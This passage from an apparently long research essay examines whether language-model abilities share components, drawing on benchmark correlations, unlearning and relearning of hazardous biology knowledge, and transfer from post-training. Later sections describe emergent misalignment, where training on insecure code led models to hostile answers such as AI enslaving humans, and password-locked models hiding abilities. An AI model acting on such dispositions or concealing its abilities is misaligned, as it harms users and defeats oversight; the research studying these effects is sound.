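Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analysed six benchmark scores for 4,576 models from the same leaderboard, and the first component accounted for 75.6% of the variation. When they controlled for size in the 3,502 models whose parameter counts they could find, all 15 pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, though the correlation between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, fell from about 0.5 to 0.32.

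In a smaller sample of 188 models with more detailed published scores, the same two benchmarks had a negative correlation of −0.64, and controlling for size barely changed it. The correlation was −0.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 among the 50 larger ones. Sha and Zhao attribute the change of sign between the samples largely to the mix of sizes. But size can't explain a negative correlation that persists among models of similar size, and they suggest that the choice of models or styles of training also contributed.

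Selection alone could produce this result. The smaller sample contains more of the well-known models, and a model can become well known for strength in one area. If strength in either mathematics or story reasoning is enough to get a model into the sample, models that are weak at both will be missing, and the two scores will be negatively correlated in the sample even if they are unrelated among all models. This doesn't show that selection is the main cause here, but it makes the sign of a residual correlation poor evidence when researchers haven't sampled models consistently.

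The correlation between scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, fell only from 0.96 across all models to 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters. A narrower range of sizes would normally weaken a correlation that came only from size, so something besides size probably links these two benchmarks. Scores on both could depend on the same components or rise with the same improvements in data.

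Many models on a leaderboard are also closely related, so their scores aren't independent evidence. Sha and Zhao count about 700 model families in more than 8,400 evaluations across all the benchmarks they studied.

### Removing the release date

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) controlled for a model's release date instead of its size. Newer models tend to be trained with more data, more computing power and better methods, so release date covers some causes that parameter count misses. Krakauer used 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval (a coding test) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

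Removing a straight-line trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77% and left an average correlation of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before the adjustment, but that figure seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. For these five, a first component of 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.87. Most of the correlation remained under either comparison. Some of the remainder may also reflect scale, because models released at the same time can still differ greatly in scale.

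Krakauer also removed the first component itself. Seven of the ten residual correlations were then negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But all five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so it is almost the same as a model's average score. Removing the average from five scores makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25 by arithmetic alone, so the negative average is not evidence of specialisation.

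The differences between pairs of benchmarks are more informative. After Krakauer removed the release-date trend, GSM8K correlated with HumanEval at 0.90, and MATH with GPQA Diamond at 0.86, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at only 0.47. The first pair combines school arithmetic with coding, and the second combines competition mathematics with science, so the groups don't follow subjects. The benchmarks within each of these two pairs are roughly similar in difficulty, so the groups may partly reflect when models began to improve on them. The pattern is based on only 19 models and could easily change.

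Not every analysis finds a dominant factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, each related differently to model size. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight, of which only one clearly correlates with size, and mainly because of a single model. The second analysis used varimax rotation, which favours factors tied to a few tests each and tends to split a general factor among them. The number of factors therefore depends partly on the method, and we can't use it to determine how many shared components the models contain.

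### Observations that could separate the explanations

The main problem is that researchers can't fully measure what made each model better, and more leaderboard data would not solve it. One alternative is to control for performance instead of scale, as *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does with fine-tuned models. It removes the effect of a model's performance on data like its training examples, then measures whether the remaining differences on two unfamiliar tests correlate. For base models, the equivalent would be to compare many models with equal prediction loss on general text. This would account for differences in data and training as well as size, but it could also remove the effect of any component that improves prediction in general.

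A better test would hold scale fixed by training pairs of networks with the same size, number of tokens and computing budget. Both networks in a pair would receive the same ordinary text, but one would also receive code and the other useless filler. If the network given code did better on proofs that contain no code, it must have learned something from code that helps with proofs. If it did not, the ordinary correlation between coding and mathematics would look more like an effect of scale.

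Researchers could also measure how much structure each model shares internally between abilities and check whether this predicts how closely those abilities are linked. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) does this for languages, correlating a measure of shared structure between languages with a measure of how well performance transfers between them, while controlling for parameter count. It also calculates the correlation within each model family, because families differ in architecture and training data. Researchers could use the same design to compare code with mathematics.

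The most direct test is to change part of one trained model and see which abilities change, since its size and training stay the same. If a package contains separate networks for code and history, damaging the code network would not change its history score. Damaging a component that a model uses for both subjects should lower both scores. Both scores could also drop because unrelated abilities are entangled in the same parameters, but differences in scale could not explain the drop.

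## Removing one ability while keeping the others

After removing an ability from a trained model, a developer can measure how much the model's other abilities decline and how much information it needs to regain the lost one. Together, these measurements show how separate the ability was from the others.

### The cost of restoring an ability

Let $A$ be the ability, and let "rest" be the model that remains after its removal. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity,

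$$\text{restoration cost} = K(A \mid \text{rest}),$$

which is the length of the shortest description of the ability for someone who already has the rest of the model. If other abilities use most of the same components, the rest of the model still contains those components, and the cost is low. If the ability has nothing in common with the others, the cost is its full length, $K(A)$.

Two invented cases show the difference. Suppose a model calculates compound interest using components for reading numbers, multiplying and repeating a step. These components take 40,000 bits and also serve hundreds of other tasks. Only a 300-bit instruction for combining them is specific to compound interest. Suppose the model also knows the opening years of 20,000 museums. Each year takes about 9 bits to store, as a company's founding year does.

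| What the developer removes | Bits needed to restore it | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction for compound interest | 300 | None |
| The instruction and the components it uses | 40,300 | Hundreds of tasks get worse |
| The museum years | 180,000 | Almost none |

The developer has no good way to remove the ability to calculate compound interest. Deleting the instruction alone is easy to undo, because a few worked examples could supply the missing 300 bits, and deleting the components damages much of the model. The museum years are easier to remove permanently because they are unrelated, so restoring half of them takes 90,000 bits.

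These are idealized estimates, and gradient descent usually needs far more text than they suggest. A model can also relearn an ability from little text because the developer never fully removed it. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model with a similar one that never had the ability. If the model that lost compound interest relearns it much faster than the other model learns it, traces of the ability must have remained.

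### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity that researchers could use to estimate restoration costs from ordinary training records. For $n$ training examples, the excess description length (EDL) is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of bits the model needs to encode the $i$-th answer before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits the final model needs for an answer in a separate test set. The sum is the length of a prequential code. The prequential regret that Yang and colleagues studied subtracts the final model's loss on the training examples instead, so it also counts what the model has merely memorised.

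For example, suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, which takes 2 bits per answer, and after 1,000 training examples both need only 0.2 bits per answer on new questions. The first model falls to 0.2 bits after ten examples and stays there, so it needs 20 + 198 = 218 bits during training. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 leaves an EDL of 18 bits. The second model improves steadily from 2 bits to 0.2, so it needs about 1,100 bits during training and has an EDL of about 900. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to learn about 50 times as much.

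Donoway and colleagues call the first case elicitation (drawing out an ability the model already has) and the second teaching. They prove that average EDL is zero when the answers are random, and that it can't be negative if no training step is expected to make the model worse. As the training set grows, they expect EDL per example to fall steadily in elicitation but possibly rise at first in teaching, because a model may need to learn several pieces before any of them helps with new questions.

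Their paper supports this with toy models and previews experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In those experiments, first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, reduced the information it needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports EDL experiments on several model families, with tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and a single example sometimes recovered much of a model's best performance.

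Donoway and colleagues explain how one example could have such a large effect. If a yes-or-no answer rules out all but one of 1,024 possible rules, it removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule. But their formal proposition assumes that only one rule fits the observed answer and that the same number of rules predict each possible answer. With two possible answers, these assumptions allow only two rules, so the answer removes one bit. A yes-or-no answer can provide 10 bits if the learner gave it a probability of 1/1,024, but such answers can't provide more than one bit on average.

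EDL distinguishes easy learning from hard learning, but it can't fully distinguish elicitation from teaching. A model may learn an ability easily because it already has the whole ability, or because it has all the components and lacks only a short instruction for combining them. The experiment with prior teaching fits the second explanation. This ambiguity matters little for measuring how separate an ability is, since the ability is easy to restore in both cases.

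A more serious problem arises with unrelated facts. If researchers train a model on the opening years of some museums and test it on others, the final model still needs 9 bits for each year in the test, so EDL is zero, just as it is for random answers. EDL can approach 180,000 bits only if the test covers the same museums as the training. If researchers pick the museum for each training question at random, they need about 210,000 questions on average to cover all 20,000.

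### Refusing to use an ability

A developer can also leave an ability in place and train the model not to use it. Further training can reverse this by changing only when the model answers, which may take very few bits however complex the ability is. A model's refusal to use an ability is therefore weak evidence of how separate that ability is from the others.

Test scores can't reliably distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't show it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show certain abilities only when the input contained a password, to test how well various techniques uncover abilities known to be there.

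A very small change can draw out an ability a model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a pretrained model's performance gap. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, less than 2% of what the museum years require. A change that small could not hold a large body of new facts, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

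### Unlearning often leaves the knowledge behind

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model, not only to stop the model from using it. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards a random direction while its activations on other text stay close to what they were.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) tested RMU and eight other methods on three open models. It measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions cover related but less dangerous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%. On one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, RMU lowered the biology score from 83.2% to 44.1% and left the MMLU score at 82.4%. By these scores alone, RMU almost perfectly separated hazardous biology from everything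 else.

Jin and colleagues then trained the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed. Its biology score rose to 78.3%. Text with little or no biology can't have supplied thousands of biology facts, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the parameters. This result doesn't test whether restoring lost facts takes a lot of training, because RMU had not removed them.

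Damage to other abilities can also be misleading. Another of the methods, CEU, lowered the same model's score on GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems, from 85.8% to 3.8%, but lowered its biology score only from 83.2% to 81.2%. If arithmetic had suffered because it shares components with hazardous biology, we would expect the biology score to fall sharply too. The method seems instead to have damaged the model in general.

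### Distillation into a fresh network

A model can behave exactly as if it had never learned something and still retain traces of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small networks whose training data they fully controlled. They trained one network with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, then tried to remove Korean. They trained another on arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For each case, they also trained a comparison network without the material to be removed.

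The researchers trained the full network and a fresh network with random starting parameters to reproduce the comparison network's outputs until they matched almost exactly, including on Korean text or multiplication problems. When they then taught all three networks the missing material, the formerly full network learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The removed ability therefore took little training to restore because of traces in the old parameters, and not only because of components it shares with English or addition.

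Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. Developers would not normally have a comparison network, so Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning into fresh networks. The fresh networks kept most of the desired abilities and relearned the removed ones more slowly than the unlearned models did, in some cases almost as slowly as networks trained on filtered data. The results depended on the unlearning method. In arithmetic, the best method left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, while RMU left 62% and 6.8%. Distillation also worked less well after RMU.

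Starting from a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly randomising the unlearned one:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0, which leaves the parameters unchanged, to 1, which replaces them entirely. They then trained the damaged network to recover the unlearned network's behaviour. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting network resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much compute.

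The results were less clear on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. On the WMDP benchmark, the method made unlearning more durable but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model needed more distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining did.

Distillation shows that a network can keep addition without multiplication. This is consistent with the compression argument, since multiplication could be a short extension of addition. Removing addition while trying to keep multiplication would be more informative, because multiplication should get worse if the two share components.

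### Confining knowledge to chosen parameters

During training, developers can try to control where a model stores knowledge so that they can remove it later. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes chosen training text update only a designated part of the network, which the developer can then delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a network with 254 million parameters, which they trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Articles about biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology, and biology articles could update only those parts. For a tenth of the other text, they switched the reserved parts off, so the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to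 zero.

They compared gradient routing with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, gradient routing left the network worse at predicting biology than either filter did. But gradient routing took 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

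The researchers then measured how much biology text each network needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary network.

| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so after gradient routing the network needed about two thirds of that amount to relearn biology. General knowledge and language skills learned from other articles may partly explain why it needed less. The routed network's weaker general performance also seems to explain part of its resistance to relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered network that performed equally well in general, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

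The filters also provide some evidence of sharing. The network trained without biology articles was worse than the ordinary network at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and environmental science, even though it trained on articles about those subjects. Biology articles must therefore contain something useful for predicting neighbouring subjects, though this could be facts, vocabulary or procedures.

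A separate experiment suggests that training tends to put new material where related material already is. Shilov and colleagues trained networks on children's stories in English and Spanish. They let labelled Spanish text update only a designated part of each network, but left some Spanish text unlabelled so that it could update any parameter. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary network would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage of Spanish into the rest of the network fell as the networks grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The results support the idea that gradient descent reuses a component once it exists, although the researchers had deliberately created this one.

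### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Gradient routing requires control over pretraining. Jin and colleagues developed a related method, REX, for mixture-of-experts models that are already pretrained. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In every layer, REX copies the eight experts that are used most for hazardous text relative to general text. Training on hazardous text then updates only the copies, while training on general text runs without them. The developer then removes the copies and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

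The table gives scores on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B before and after the 250 million tokens of further training.

| Method | WMDP biology before | MMLU before | WMDP biology after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 83.2 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 82.4 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| REX, new experts present during further training | 32.4 | 77.2 | 42.8 | 78.7 |
| REX, new experts removed before further training | 32.4 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 79.4 |

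Jin and colleagues emphasise the third row, where the developer does the further training with the hazardous experts in place, so they absorb related updates, and removes them afterwards. But someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the last row is a better guide to what happens after release. In that row, REX still lasts longer than RMU, but the biology score recovers by about 31 points instead of 10.

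The new experts contain much of the knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned model raised the biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts before the RMU step lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts barely changed it.

Yet in Qwen3.5, removing the new experts without the RMU step still left a biology score of 62.9%. With the new experts, the model cleaned by RMU could score about 80%. Much of the same knowledge therefore seems to have existed in two places, which is unsurprising because the new experts began as copies. Researchers can judge how separate an ability is from where it is stored only if they find every copy.

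REX also did more damage to neighbouring knowledge. The abstract reports that MMLU changes by less than 3 points, but this compares the model with and without its new experts. Compared with the original model, MMLU fell by 5.2 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for between 57% and 75% of the drop in each of the three models. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on these subjects after REX, and 85.8% when only the RMU step was applied to the original model. On the other subjects, it scored 83.2% and 84.2% respectively.

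RMU preserved neighbouring subjects better than REX did, but its removal was less durable. We would expect this if hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology, so that thoroughly removing one also removes some of the other. The overlap could also be in the training text, because papers about dangerous pathogens contain plenty of ordinary biology. REX may also have removed more than it needed to.

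The results for cybersecurity differ from those for biology. On Qwen3.5, REX lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 28.2% and MMLU by only 1.7 points. After the new experts were removed and the model was trained further, the cybersecurity score rose to 35.9%. The multiple-choice questions mostly measure what a model knows about attacks, not whether it can carry them out. They are therefore a weak test of whether hacking ability returns more easily than biology, as we might expect because hacking seems more procedural.

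### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is not to train the model on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The stricter of its filters removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing subject, over ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. But they could still use the missing information when it appeared in their context. The filter had kept out the facts but not the general procedures for using them, as the compression argument predicts.

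### Whether facts and procedures differ

The evidence on facts mostly fits the prediction. When researchers kept biology text out of training or confined its effects, the models needed a lot of text to learn biology later, and their general abilities suffered little. But facts in biology help to predict one another and facts in neighbouring subjects, so biology should take less training to restore than an equally long list of unrelated facts, such as museum years.

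There is much less evidence on procedures. Lee and colleagues tested both arithmetic and Korean, but their results can't be directly compared to see how hard the two abilities were to restore, because the study measured accuracy for arithmetic and prediction loss for Korean, and the two networks had different training data. Korean also combines grammar, which applies to many sentences, with vocabulary, which a learner largely has to memorise word by word.

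The abilities can be compared only roughly, by how much randomisation each required. A value of $\alpha = 0.2$ already made the removal of Korean noticeably more durable, while multiplication and division required at least 0.55. Multiplication may depend more on components that addition also uses, so training restores them along with addition unless the damage is severe. The difference in randomisation might equally reflect differences between the two setups.

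None of these studies removes both a procedure and a body of unrelated facts from the same network and compares the bits needed to restore them. Researchers could make this comparison by training several copies of a network on the same general text, with multiplication left out of the training data for some copies and invented facts left out for others. They could then teach each copy what it lacks, calculate the EDL, and check the other abilities for damage. If the compression argument is right, the number of bits needed should double when the number of missing facts doubles, but barely change when the test includes twice as many multiplication problems.

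## Raising one ability without raising the others

Developers usually raise one ability by training a pretrained model on a new objective. Pretraining rewards a component for every kind of text it helps to predict. Post-training on mathematics problems rewards the same component only for its effect on mathematics, regardless of whether coding gets better or worse. So even if pretraining makes abilities improve together, post-training could improve one without improving the others.

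Suppose a model's mathematics score depends on a component for careful step-by-step work, which coding also uses, and on methods that only mathematics uses. If training adds methods, only the mathematics score rises. If training improves the shared component, the coding score rises too. If training adapts that component to mathematics in a way that makes it less useful for coding, the coding score falls. Only the first outcome counts directly against the claim that targeted training can't separate abilities.

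### Training on mathematics problems

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy to reproduce a larger model's correct worked solutions token by token. They trained another with reinforcement learning, having it write its own solutions and making the ones that reached the right answer more probable.

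The table gives average scores on groups of four benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Base model | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning, medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions, false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

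The two copies gained similar amounts in mathematics, but on the last group one copy's score fell by more than half and the other's rose. A gain in mathematics therefore doesn't determine what happens to other abilities.

The rise in the middle row probably overstates how much reinforcement learning improved other abilities. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other benchmarks by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning on this group, the result is about 80%, but it would be about 15% without one planning benchmark, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, scored the same base model at 54.3, so it could probably plan better than 10.7 suggests. The low score may partly reflect formatting errors, which are common in base models. Donoway and colleagues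 distinguish learning a format, which happens early in training, from acquiring an ability.

### The same problems in two models

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been post-trained, on mathematics problems from the same collection. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
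|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

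On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell, though a few of the changes were under one point. If mathematics and planning used the same components in every model, we would expect the two models' scores to change in the same direction more often.

The large gains on CoQA probably have little to do with mathematics. Gemma gained 26 points there but only about 2 on average across the four mathematics benchmarks. CoQA scores an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer, so a model could gain a lot just by answering more briefly.

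Some of the losses are doubtful for a similar reason. After fine-tuning on examples, both models scored 0.0 on a science benchmark where they had scored 42.2 and 36.7. Knowledge rarely disappears that completely, so it seems more likely that the models failed to give answers in the expected form.

Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3's IFEval score from 69.2 to 70.0, while Cheng and colleagues found a drop of 6.6 points. The details of the training run seem to matter as much as its subject.

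Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen3's mathematics training raised its score on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, from 23.6 to 30.2. Its AIME 2024 mathematics score also rose, from 33.1 to 46.2. We would expect this if practice at coding helps with mathematics, but the comparison involves only two training runs.

### How far the model moves

Reinforcement learning may disturb other abilities less because it starts from what the model already writes. Huan and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the trained models' predictions had moved from the base model's. The divergence was 0.372 on mathematics and 0.283 on instruction following for a copy fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning, compared with 0.084 and 0.019 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning. When asked for a resignation email, the copy fine-tuned on long reasoning filled its response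 with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a mathematical derivation.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, regardless of the training method. In a small test problem where the researchers could calculate the correct answers with the least divergence, fine-tuning on those answers did better than reinforcement learning. The relationship is weaker in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and drops in performance on other tasks, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in those drops.

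Fine-tuning on examples can also transfer well. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that it does when the training data includes varied prompts and worked reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), performance in other subjects fell at first, then recovered and improved, so researchers who stop early may record a loss that more training would have reversed. Stronger models learned habits such as backtracking even from a toy arithmetic game, while weaker ones copied only the length of the solutions. The models' safety got worse even as their reasoning improved.

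### Strategies that spread

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for why transfer is so uneven. They suppose that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategy it picks. With one training problem $x$ and a new problem $x'$, the probability of strategy $z$ becomes

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}\right]^{c},$$

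where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$ are the probabilities before and after training, and $c$ measures how similar the model's representations of the two problems are.

For example, suppose a model chooses equally often between writing equations and recalling a fact, and training on mathematics makes it write equations 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. On a new problem with $c = 0.5$, the odds become $9^{0.5} = 3$ to 1, so the model writes equations 75% of the time. Its chance of choosing well rises from 50% to 75% on a physics problem that needs equations, but falls to 25% on a history problem that needs a fact. With $c = 0$, the chance stays at 50%. The same training can therefore raise one ability, lower another and leave a third unchanged.

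The theory assumes that the network's features are fixed, which may not hold in real training, but some evidence supports it. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3's answers to 240 questions before and after mathematics training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Still, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy not found in any of the 16 earlier answers to the same question.

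Even in mathematics, narrowing the choice of strategies can reduce the number of different problems a model is able to solve. On AIME 2024, Qwen3's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a loss of only two problems out of 30. The base model could already solve most of these problems occasionally, so much of the gain came from making an existing ability more reliable.

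### Some abilities respond to almost any training

A model's mathematics improves easily even when it is trained on other subjects. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on any of four subjects raised the mathematics score of a small Qwen3 model, while logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained larger models on six subjects and found that mathematics, code and science improved readily with training on other subjects. The paper attributes this to how often mathematics, code and science appear in earlier training.

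In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. However, training that checked answers against a known solution gave only limited gains on open-ended requests.

Training on chat requests is unlikely to teach a model much mathematics. If it raises mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics problems does, it probably draws out an ability that pretraining had already produced. The abilities then rise together because they all benefit from longer or more careful answers. This is a kind of sharing, but it is weak evidence about whether the model uses the same components to do algebra and to write programs.

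The gains outside the trained subject can also be modest. *ROSS* (2026) trained a model on selected parts of its own mathematics solutions. The model's scores rose by 2.2 and 3.9 points on two coding benchmarks and by 1.3 points on an instruction-following benchmark.

### Insecure code and unrelated behaviour

The clearest case of narrow training with wide effects involves behaviour rather than skill. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) first reported it, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extended the work. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it.

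The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the training examples spread. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class. But training on number sequences generated by a model told to be evil did.

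Stopping training early doesn't seem to let a model learn the task without the side effects. In a Qwen model, harmful tendencies began to diverge from those of a model trained on secure code after about 40 steps, while the model was still improving at the coding task. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't depend on earlier post-training.

Betley and colleagues also report that *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) found higher rates of emergent misalignment in larger models, except in the Gemma family. If networks shared components only because they lacked capacity, we would expect misalignment to spread less in larger models. However, small models may also be worse at picking up the intention behind the examples, which could contribute to their lower rates.

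### Why the general change is easier to learn

Training on insecure code can make a model hostile elsewhere, though the task doesn't require it. A later study by Soligo and others, summarised in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), offers a reason why gradient descent finds this solution. Becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the model's parameters than becoming misaligned in only one field, and the general solution is more stable. A penalty on drift can suppress the spread of misalignment, but the spread returns after a little training without the penalty.

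A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Every prompt has a general feature with value 1, and medical prompts also have a medical feature with value 0.5. The model's tendency to give bad advice is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The model is trained only on medical prompts, with a target tendency of 1.

| Solution | General weight | Medical weight | Size of change | Tendency on medical prompts | Tendency elsewhere |
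|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Found by gradient descent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 |

Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and changes the general weight more because the general feature is larger. It ends with less than half the change the narrow solution needs, and most of the bad behaviour spreads to other subjects.

The general solution changes something the model already uses everywhere, while the narrow one must also specify where the change applies. What the general solution changes may be quite simple in real models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters in just 9 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. This result supports the compression argument's claim that training favours shared solutions when they are available, although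 the size of a parameter change is not the same as its description length.

But the result is about dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do, not abilities. GPT-4o could already write both secure and insecure code and describe a villain's plans. Training changed which of these it did, and that may take very few bits. Changing one general tendency can't give a model a proof technique it lacks. The closest parallel is reinforcement learning on mathematics, where much of the gain also comes from changing what the model tends to do.

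### Keeping a change narrow

In the toy model, only the narrow solution fits once prompts from other subjects are added with a target of zero. Kaczér and colleagues tested this and other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it separately on bad answers in code, law, medicine and security, and measured harmful answers both in the trained field and on general questions.

The table averages their results over the four fields. Incoherent answers are ones that make little sense.

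| Remedy | Harmful answers in the trained field | Harmful answers elsewhere | Incoherent answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Penalty on drift from the original model | 19.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Steering with a "persona vector" | 22.8% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random | 35.5% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| 5% ordinary examples, specially selected | 36.3% | 1.0% | 13.4% |

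The persona vector is a pattern of internal activity associated with evil answers. The researchers added it during training so that training would push the parameters less in that direction. The selected examples were good answers, excluding refusals, to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did.

With the selected examples, the model learned the narrow behaviour fully and almost none of it spread. The general solution is therefore easier to reach, but a developer can reach the narrow one with a small amount of the right data. Each result comes from a single run, though the larger 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

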